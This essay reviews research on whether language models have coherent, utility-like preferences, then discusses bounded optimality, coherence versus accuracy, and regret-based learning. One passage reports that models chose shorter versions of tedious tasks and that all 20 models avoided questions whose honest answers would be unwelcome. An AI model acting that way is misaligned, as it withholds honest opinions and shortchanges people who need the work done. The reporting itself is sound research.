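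In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told each model to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. Models answer partly at random, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times and recorded how often each outcome won. Here, "prefers" means only that a model picks one outcome more often than the other.

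They then looked for a set of utilities that would fit the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 73% of the time. A computer adjusts the utilities until they fit some of the answers as closely as possible, and the researchers check how well they predict the rest. Good predictions mean that the choices come close to following one ranking.

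They also repeatedly picked three outcomes at random and counted how often the choices among them formed a cycle. Neither test measures whether choices satisfy independence or continuity, since none of these outcomes is a lottery.

### Why the order of the options matters

Many models tend to pick the option in a particular position, whatever it is. Imagine an extreme case, a model that always picks the first option on the list. What a researcher concludes about it depends on how she presents the pairs:

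- If she puts each pair in a random order and asks once, the recorded choices are coin tosses, so 25% of triples form cycles.
- If she lists each pair alphabetically, the model always picks the option that comes earlier in the alphabet. Its choices are perfectly transitive.
- If she asks about each pair in both orders and averages the answers, every result is 50–50, and the model appears to be indifferent to everything.

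Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options. They think a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference in the only way the question allows. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 came first. It chose the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging also produced utilities that predicted other choices better.

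This is good evidence that position bias can coexist with real preferences. But the test can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences, like the graduate's inability to rank medicine against music. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it kept answering "A" at $3,100 and even $3,500, it would seem to have a gap like the graduate's. The example goes straight from $3,000 to $10,000, so it doesn't test this. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models chose more decisively, and they treat this as a sign of completeness, but their measure doesn't distinguish gaps from indifference.

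### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They found that cycles became much rarer as models improved, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

They also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For each lottery, they compared the utility inferred from the model's choices with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their odds. The gap was smaller in more capable models, which means they came closer to expected utility. The same trend held when models had to estimate the odds themselves, as with whether a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election. There, the correlation between capability and the size of the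 gap was −0.68. A small average gap doesn't rule out Allais preferences, though, because those appear only in particular combinations of lotteries.

The models in this study had nothing at stake, since nobody was going to give them a kayak. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment the models picked between two questions and answered the one they had picked. There were 200 questions, most of them from the website Quora. In another, they picked between tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations, and began work. (The researchers cut them off after a few hundred words, but the models didn't know this would happen.)

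To measure capability, Wang and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which their models scored from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They compared these scores with the logarithm of each model's cycle rate, so a negative correlation means that more capable models had fewer cycles:

| Experiment | Models | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | below 0.01 |
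| Questions, without strongly position-biased models | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Work tasks, without strongly position-biased models | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

Wang and colleagues removed models whose position bias would make them pick the same position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. On the questions, the rank correlation between capability and cycles weakened further, from −0.65 to −0.43, and was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, hardly any relationship remained, and they acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the original result. But 13 models are too few to settle the matter, because a correlation of −0.25 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.35.

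Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. They are right if the question is whether someone can rely on a model's choices, since whoever writes the list can influence a biased model. On the questions, Llama 3.3 70B was biased enough to pick the first of two equally attractive options 94% of the time. But part of the improvement in more capable models may come only from reading both options, which matters if the question is whether their preferences are better ordered. Models that reasoned before answering had less than half as much position bias on the questions as those that didn't, and about a quarter as much on the work tasks.

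Decisiveness complicates the result too. Suppose a model has a single fixed ranking, but chooses the better option in any pair only with probability p. The chance that its choices among three options form a cycle is then

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

Suppose a model ranks three options, and each of its pairwise choices independently follows that ranking with probability p. The chance that its choices form a cycle is 24% when p is 0.6, 9% when p is 0.9, and 1% when p is 0.99. The ranking is equally orderly in all three cases, and only the noise differs. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the work tasks. So more capable models may produce fewer cycles because they follow their rankings more reliably or have fewer near-ties, rather than because weaker models have circular preferences.

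The trend on the questions holds when capability is measured in other ways, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.82 across six alternative measures. But one of the six was the model's release date, which gave −0.69. Newer models differ from older ones not only in ability but also in their training data, in how developers train them to follow instructions and in whether they reason before answering. We can't tell from twenty models which of these differences reduces the cycles.

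### Prices that don't add up

An agent can rank options transitively and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking six models to judge what a person with stated tastes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

The models estimated two things: the most the person would pay for a single item and, given two items with prices, how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $350 and $380. Then X leaves her $50 better off and Y leaves her $80 better off, so the price of Y would have to rise by $30 to make her indifferent. If the model instead answers $70 for the pair, no set of values for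 the flights can fit all its answers.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each. They split the questions into nine groups and, for each group, found the values that best fitted the model's average answers. Five of the six models failed a statistical test of consistency in all nine groups, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four.

| Model | Typical misfit, flights | Apartments | Hotels | Reversals, out of 48 pairs |
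|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

The misfit is expressed as a share of the listed prices. A reversal is a pair of items for which the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different items, much like the preference reversals people show with lotteries.

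These results only partly conflict with the trend in cycles. The three models available only as paid services, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had smaller misfits on apartments and hotels than the three released for anyone to run. But Claude Opus 4.8 had more reversals than any other model. Qwen's low counts may partly reflect noise, since inconsistencies are harder to detect when answers vary a lot from one call to the next.

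The test is also stricter than the VNM axioms because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. An expected utility maximizer on a tight budget could therefore fail it. For example, someone with only $400 for a flight can't offer $460 for a better one. The models were also predicting another person's preferences rather than expressing their own. People's stated prices, too, are known to depend on how the question is asked, and Ford and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than the people they stand in for.

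### Testing the conditions one at a time

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models whose internal workings are public, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter directly from the model. For most tests, they presented every pair in both orders and removed the effect of position.

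In the easiest test, all twelve models always favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk. They also respected continuity, meaning that as one portfolio gradually improved, each model's preference between it and another switched at some point. Transitivity was nearly perfect in most models. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third at least 95.7% of the time in eleven of the models and 85.7% of the time in Claude 4.5 Haiku, compared with 50% for random choice.

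Every model was averse to risk. A simple utility function that rewards return and penalizes risk accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the seven public models favoured one portfolio over another.

The models did badly on two other tests. One offered two identical portfolios, and a model got a perfect score of 1 if it picked each letter half the time. The other added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one original over the other. The score is 1 if the odds don't change and 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 if they triple. Buchanan and Foster call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a condition on menus, like the one that Sen's polite guest breaks, and is different from the VNM independence axiom.

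| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Extra inferior option | Sensitivity to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 |

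A model that scores zero when the options are identical almost always gives the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs the investor nothing, since the portfolio is the same either way.

The scores with an extra inferior option favour models that don't react much to anything. Llama 3.1 (8B), one of the smallest models, did best, but this is weak evidence that capability makes models less coherent. The last column measures how strongly a model responds to an extra percentage point of expected return. That point changes the odds by about 4% in Llama and more than quadruples them in Gemma 4. If we take the average scores at face value, the inferior option changed Gemma's choices about as much as 2 percentage points of return would, and Llama's about as much as 4. Measured this way, Gemma was more consistent.

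The extra option also mattered only when the original two were closely matched. It changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to the other, but seldom changed which one it preferred. Decoys like this have a similarly limited effect on people.

### Preferences that don't motivate

If a model's choices fit a utility function, one might expect the model to work harder for outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or religions, saving animals of different species, and adopting various political policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94% and a minimum of 88.9%.

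They then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a specific outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome that the model had ranked in the top third and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

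| Difference between the prompts | Wins for the first, excluding ties | Clear improvements, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | Not applicable |

The 28 are the combinations of seven models and four tasks. Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the writing, even compared with offering nothing. This result is hard to dismiss because the models could write better when a prompt urged them to, and the judges noticed. The models also took account of what the sponsor would pay for, since they wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful.

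A defender of the fitted utilities could say that the models had no reason to believe the sponsor was real, or that they already wrote as well as they thought the task required. Either may be true, but then the utilities describe how a model answers questions about outcomes, and we can't assume that they guide the rest of its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found a closer connection when the behaviour was itself a choice, which is much more like the original test than writing a better grant proposal is. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, their largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

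The VNM theorem allows for this. The fitted utilities represent only a model's choices between pairs of outcomes, and a model could make those choices with perfect consistency without pursuing any of the outcomes.

### Errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite trend, but they use "incoherence" to mean something different. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into bias and variance, as Gigerenzer does to explain why simple rules can predict well. They then calculated

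incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes differ between attempts and cancel out on average. Models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

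An agent can break the axioms without any variance. Tversky's buyer has the same cyclic preferences every time anyone asks her, so she would get a perfect score on this measure if she made the same mistakes each time. An agent that satisfies the axioms can still vary a lot. For example, an investor who maximizes expected utility but sees a different random sample of past prices each time will choose different shares without contradicting herself.

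Since incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has a value of 1 for each. The total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

The finding about length could still matter for the axioms. If an agent's aims shift at random during a long task, its later choices may undo earlier ones, as the academic's trades with his dean do. The variance of the final results doesn't show whether this happens, so researchers would have to examine the sequence of actions for wasted steps.

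### Does consistency make models succeed?

Some of the best evidence that consistency and success go together in language models concerns probabilities rather than preferences. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated how much a trader could make from contradictions in the answers. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, it should accept a price of 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the first party wins, and the same price for a similar ticket on the second. A trader who sells it both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1. Models whose answers allowed less profit also tended to make more accurate forecasts.

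Among the economists whom Berg and colleagues asked about prostate cancer, consistency and accuracy had no such link. One likely reason is that language models differ far more in general ability than economists do. A weak model will make more mistakes in logic and also know less about the world, so its consistency and accuracy will both be low, even if neither affects the other. A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing much. If she gives every event a 50% chance, she never contradicts herself about an event and its opposite, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

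The correlation between capability and cycles has the same weakness. It would appear if coherence helped models succeed, if training for other abilities also made them more coherent, or if newer models simply had both. To separate these explanations, someone would have to change how consistent one model is without changing its other abilities, then measure how well it works.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen utility function, once with almost no aversion to risk and once with more, and report that its choices matched the targets closely. To test whether consistency improves performance, researchers could train one copy of a model on choices that fit a single utility function and another on equally many choices that contradict one another, then give both the same budget to manage. They could also make a model more consistent without training by asking every question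 with the options in both orders and averaging the answers, which removes much of the position bias. Nobody seems to have raised the consistency of a model's preferences in such a way and then measured how well it does on other tasks.

Even if such an experiment found a benefit, a model's usefulness would still depend on what it consistently preferred. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability. All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A model with these preferences could satisfy every axiom and be less useful to people who need tedious work done or want an honest opinion.

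Some capable models are noticeably inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37 on the capability index, about three times the weakest model's score, yet it would pick the second of two equally attractive work tasks about 98% of the time. On the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had four times the position bias of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model of all. So a model can do a lot of useful work and still make choices that no fixed ranking of the tasks explains.

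But these inconsistencies did not make the models perform worse, because neither task was better by any objective the researchers had set. A model that always picked the second of two computer programs, even when only the first worked, would fail at its job, and its developers would have a reason to retrain it. Buchanan and Foster's results fit this account. Their models never favoured a clearly worse portfolio and were inconsistent mostly when the options were identical or nearly tied, which is where Grace's force for coherence should be weakest.

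## What a theory of rational agency should keep

Expected utility can be a standard for judging an agent's results, a description of the choices that good agents make, or a procedure for making them. A theory of rational agency can keep one of these roles and drop the others. For example, suppose a developer retrains a model because it picked a program that doesn't work. If she judges the model by its average results over many tasks, she is using expected utility as a standard, but she needn't suppose that the model calculates utilities or that any utility function fits its choices.

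Hardly anyone defends calculating expected utility as an everyday procedure, and in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* Schwarz shows that calculating can make things worse. Suppose you can turn left, turn right, or sit down to work out which turn is better and then take it. If working it out takes any effort, the third option is worth less than taking the better turn straight away. Similarly, a musician who evaluated every note before playing it would ruin the performance. Schwarz thinks habits, plans and rules of thumb are often efficient ways to maximize expected utility.

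But the traveller may not know which turn is better, and no habit will help him find out. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Saying "181 and 457" maximizes your expected utility, and the answer follows from arithmetic you already accept, yet you would almost certainly fail.

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski 2019) makes a similar argument against economists who claim only that people choose *as if* they maximized expected utility. If someone's choices always match the answers to an intractable problem, she has solved the problem, so it can't have been intractable. When problems are hard enough, therefore, expected utility doesn't describe what limited agents do, and by Camara's trilemma it may not describe what they should do either.

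Bossaerts and colleagues exaggerate how soon ranking bundles becomes difficult as the number of goods grows. They calculate that ranking all the bundles that can be made from ten goods may take 102,247,563 comparisons, but that figure is the number of ways to rank ten items if ties are allowed. Ten goods make 1,024 bundles, which form only 523,776 pairs. A shopper who values each good separately can rank the bundles by adding up at most ten numbers for each one. Ranking becomes seriously difficult when there are many goods that affect one another's value.

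### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), keep expected utility as a standard and drop the other two roles. A designer has a machine M and can install any program l that M can run. She also has a utility function U and a probability p(E) for each environment E that the agent might meet. The value of a program is the average utility of what happens when M runs it:

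V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(history that l produces on M in E)

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value of all the programs its machine M can run. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain anything like it.

The history on which an agent is judged includes the time it spends deciding. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move but lose on the clock, since Russell and Subramanian remark that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best average score under tournament rules, so some program can always meet the standard of being the best that the computer can run.

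They work out the best program for simple cases such as a machine that sorts letters and jams if the next letter arrives too soon. Suppose it has between 0 and 10 seconds for each letter, with every length of time equally likely, and three rules for reading an address:

| Rule | Time needed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

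The slow rule is the most accurate but finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so on its own it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium rule scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the quick rule and then the medium one also scores 0.25, and no other sequence does better. If the machine always had eight seconds, it should use the slow rule.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people and call it resource-rational analysis. They ask which procedure h, of all those a brain could carry out, maximizes

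expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of the time and effort h takes

Psychologists compare what people do with the procedure that would be optimal given the brain's assumed limits, and if the two don't match, they revise those assumptions. But a psychologist who can choose the limits after seeing the mistakes can make almost any mistake look optimal, just as someone who can redescribe the outcomes can make any choice look consistent. The limits therefore need independent support, such as measurements of how fast neurons fire.

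V is an expected utility, so a designer who ranks programs by V satisfies the axioms in her choice of programs. In a sense, then, expected utility still applies, but to programs instead of acts. Russell and Subramanian assume this in their definition and don't argue for it. A designer could instead rank programs by Buchak's risk-weighted formula, or by their worst result, and there would still be a best program for the machine. Even if the designer satisfies the axioms, the agent may not. The chooser that Howes and colleagues simulated earned more by using decoys as evidence, and its choices still depended on the menu.

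Choosing a program also takes computation. An agent that reasons about how to reason must decide how long to spend doing so, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for designers, concedes that finding the best program will usually be intractable. He adds that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face.

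The regress doesn't threaten bounded optimality as a standard. A program can be the best one for a machine even if nobody has proved it, as a route can be the shortest even if the driver doesn't know. Evolution and training can also improve a program without anyone comparing all the alternatives. But the objection does show that bounded optimality, like expected utility, doesn't supply a procedure for meeting it. Telling a chess programmer to write the best program for her computer doesn't help her write it. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

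### Coming closer to coherence

If a limited agent can't be fully coherent, perhaps it should be as coherent as it can. The philosopher Julia Staffel defends this view for probability judgements, partly using results from her work with Glauber De Bona. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50%. We can score her by adding the squared distances between each probability and the truth, where lower scores are better. The nearest consistent pair is 60% and 40%.

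| | 70% and 50% | 65% and 45% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if it rains | 0.34 | 0.325 | 0.32 |
| Score if it stays dry | 0.74 | 0.725 | 0.72 |

She becomes more accurate with each step, whatever the weather. More generally, for a range of ways to measure accuracy and distance, moving any inconsistent set of probabilities any part of the way in a straight line to the nearest consistent set improves its accuracy in every possible case. With £1 tickets, the sure profit a trader could make from her contradiction also falls, from 20p at the start to 10p at the halfway point.

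Not every switch to consistent probabilities would improve her score. If she switched to 50% and 50%, for example, her score in the event of rain would worsen from 0.34 to 0.50. No result this general can hold for cyclic preferences. Tversky's buyer could reach any of three different orderings by reversing one preference, and she may choose one that leads to more mistakes than her cycle did.

Thorstad replies in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024) that these results compare finished sets of beliefs, while a limited agent has to choose a way of forming them. He thinks that, beyond some point, making an agent more coherent makes its judgements less accurate or its decisions worse.

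One of his examples is a shopper who buys cereal every week. On her first visit she thinks carefully and chooses Mighty Muesli over Good Granola. After that she buys the muesli out of habit, while its makers slowly shrink the box and raise the price. Months later she happens to reconsider and switches to granola. The week before, she took the muesli even though the granola was ten cents cheaper than it is now and the cereals were otherwise the same, so her choices in those two weeks conflict. She could have avoided the conflict by deciding every week on quality alone, but then she would have kept buying the worse deal indefinitely.

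Thorstad denies that the shopper has simply changed her preferences, since her tastes are the same and she has learned nothing new about the cereals that week. The example does show that a less coherent shopper can do better than a more coherent one. But her mistake was buying the muesli in the previous weeks, and her inconsistency appeared only when she corrected it. If she had thought carefully every week, she would have been consistent and bought the right cereal, but she would have spent a lot of time in the shop.

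His other main example is a variant of take-the-best that waits until one city is ahead by two cues before it stops. Unlike the original, this rule can go in circles:

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Thorstad expects it to be more accurate than take-the-best because a single misleading cue is less likely to determine its choice, and because it approaches tallying as the required lead grows. That is doubtful, since tallying did slightly worse than take-the-best in the contests with simplified cues.

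Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that humans are the most sophisticated creatures on the planet but also by far the least coherent. He suggests that complex thinking gives us better answers and more ways to contradict ourselves. Humans may seem less coherent partly because psychologists test them much more often, and experimenters have found menu effects in bees and even in amoeba-like organisms. But part of his explanation is plausible whether or not the comparison holds. An agent with several methods can choose one that suits the problem, and two methods will sometimes give different answers to the same question.

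The two arguments are compatible. De Bona and Staffel's results give the forecaster a good reason to correct her probabilities if she can easily see the nearest consistent pair. With thousands of logically connected claims, finding the nearest consistent set may take more computation than she has. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for AI safety, similarly argues that we should not expect a machine with limited computation to produce probability estimates that obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

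One could still insist that a limited agent ought to be as coherent as possible, even if this makes its beliefs and decisions worse. Thorstad asks why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. The alternative is to treat coherence as one good among several, but this requires explaining how much accuracy an agent should give up for it. If we judge agents by an objective fixed in advance, they should give up none, except where coherence helps them achieve that objective.

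### A farmer with one decision to make

The economist Charles Manski doubts that coherence across different menus should matter to a decision-maker. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), he imagines a farmer who has to choose a crop and wants as much profit as possible. The axioms constrain what the farmer would choose from every possible menu, including menus he will never see. Manski thinks advice should instead help the farmer with the choice he actually faces.

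Manski finds only two rules that everyone should accept on this basis. The farmer shouldn't pick a dominated option, and when he knows the odds, his choice should respect monotonicity. People broke this condition in Dembo and colleagues' experiment when they paid extra for the same chances. If an objective has just two outcomes, such as living and dying, monotonicity ranks all options by the chance of the better outcome, exactly as expected utility does. With more outcomes, it permits many different choices, and Manski considers every choice that respects both rules rational.

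He applies this to transitivity with a farmer who has three fields and doesn't know what kind of year is coming. The profit from each field is:

| | Good year for corn | Good year for soy |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 2 | −1 |
| Soy | −1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the first field the farmer can plant corn or soy, in the second soy or nothing, and in the third corn or nothing. Suppose he plants corn in the first and soy in the second, and leaves the third empty. He has chosen corn over soy, soy over nothing, and nothing over corn, which is a cycle. Yet he is certain of a total profit of 1. The reverse cycle guarantees the same profit, while each of the six transitive plans has one kind of year in which it makes nothing or loses money.

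The farmer's choices are consistent with the axioms if the outcome is his total profit, because he is then choosing once, among eight plans for the whole farm. An expected utility maximizer who needed a profit of 1 to repay a loan, and cared about nothing else, would choose the same plan.

Manski also dismisses the money pump as a story about a "strangely memoriless and myopic" trader. That criticism is fair to the simple version, but the academic in Gustafsson's example remembers everything, plans ahead and still pays.

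The best answer to Manski starts from his concession that an agent facing a series of choices has to consider the whole series. Someone who programs an industrial robot or a trading system commits it in advance to a choice from each menu it might face. A menu that is hypothetical today may turn up tomorrow, so the more likely the menus are, the more reason the programmer has to care about consistency between them.

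Repetition also gives her a reason to care about averages. Manski considers it rational to choose the option with the highest median payoff. Someone who does this will turn down a sure £1,000 for a 51% chance of £1,001. If she does so a thousand times, with independent risks, she will end up with about £510,000 instead of £1 million, and her chance of getting more than £1 million is practically zero. If she applied the same criterion to the whole series, she would gamble only once. Buchak's formula can also favour different choices when applied to a whole series. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to pounds, a 50% chance of £300 is worth £75, less than a sure £100. But a thousand independent chances of this kind are together worth about £147,000, much more than the £100,000 she would get by taking the sure money every time.

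So a programmer who rejects expected utility for single gambles may still install a program that closely follows it. This reasoning holds only when the stakes are small compared with the total and the gambles don't all go badly together. It gives no reason to be consistent across choices that will never arise, and it barely applies to the graduate, who chooses a career once.

### Guarantees without beliefs

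An agent that chooses repeatedly can also do well without knowing any odds. Suppose it chooses among N options in each of T rounds, every option pays between 0 and 1, and the agent learns after each round what all of them paid. The multiplicative-weights rule then works like this:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
3. When the payoffs arrive, multiply each option's weight by e^(η × its payoff), where η is a small fixed number.
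4. Go back to step 2.

The agent's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed option in hindsight minus the agent's own total. If η = √(8 ln N / T), its expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, or about 0.01 units per round. Here η is about 0.043, so a payoff of 1 raises an option's weight by about 4.4%. An option 100 units ahead of another has about 73 times the other's weight.

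The proof keeps track of the sum of the weights. The sum starts at N and ends up at least as large as the weight of the best option, e^(ηG), where G is that option's total payoff. In each round the logarithm of the sum grows by at most η times the agent's expected payoff plus η²/8. If A is the agent's total expected payoff, it follows that

ηG − ln N ≤ ηA + Tη²/8

and therefore that G − A is at most (ln N)/η + Tη/8. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, each of these two terms is about 54.

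The proof assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from. It holds even if an opponent who knows the rule sets them, as long as he can't foresee the random draws. The agent has no beliefs about the world, and it will often randomize between options that it has no reason to think equally good. We use expected payoff only to judge how well the agent does.

The guarantee is weak when even the best fixed option does badly. If one option pays 1 in odd rounds and nothing in even ones, and another does the opposite, the best fixed option earns half of what is available, and an agent with no regret may earn no more than that. We could add "alternate between the two" to the list of options. The bound on regret grows slowly as the list gets longer, reaching only about 263 for a million options, but the agent then has to track all million in every round and see what each would have paid. If it sees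 only the payoff of the option it took, a standard rule for that case guarantees an expected regret of at most about 680 with ten options.

### Promises and tests

Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned by choosing differently, which is a strange measure when someone else predicts the agent's choices. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor puts 0.9 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can also take an open box containing 0.1. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both pays 0.1 more, so an agent that always takes both has no regret, but it earns only 0.1 per round. An agent that always takes only the closed box earns 0.9 per round, even though its regret is 0.1 per round.

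Philosophers disagree about which agent is rational. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, side with the one that earns more, and their theory refers only to rewards the agent actually receives. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

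- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on π. In round t, the agent chooses between a known payment, which varies by round, and a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. A perfect reasoner would calculate the digit, but a limited agent can't, and standard theory doesn't cover how it should choose.

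Taking x always pays x, so the hypothesis "take x and expect x" is always borne out, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, about half the tests of "take the digit and expect 0.49" pay 1. Their average reward is above 0.49, so the estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same goes for 0.499, and so on. The estimates therefore approach at least ½ or x, whichever is larger, and by the first condition the agent's average reward has to match them. This requires taking the digit when x is below ½ and taking x when x is above ½, apart from a vanishing share of rounds. The agent therefore bets as if each digit had a 50% chance of being 1, although it never assigns a probability to anything.

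Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control by promising a reward, and none may bid more than it owns. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and keeps the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even those that go broke get further chances.

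"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proves that if one option reliably pays at least some amount, and simple programs can identify the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. If an option's payoffs are random, or unpredictable with the agent's computing power, the agent will eventually average at least their mean. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. The agent thus learns to achieve expected reward, though the theory makes this easier by judging the agent on average reward from the start.

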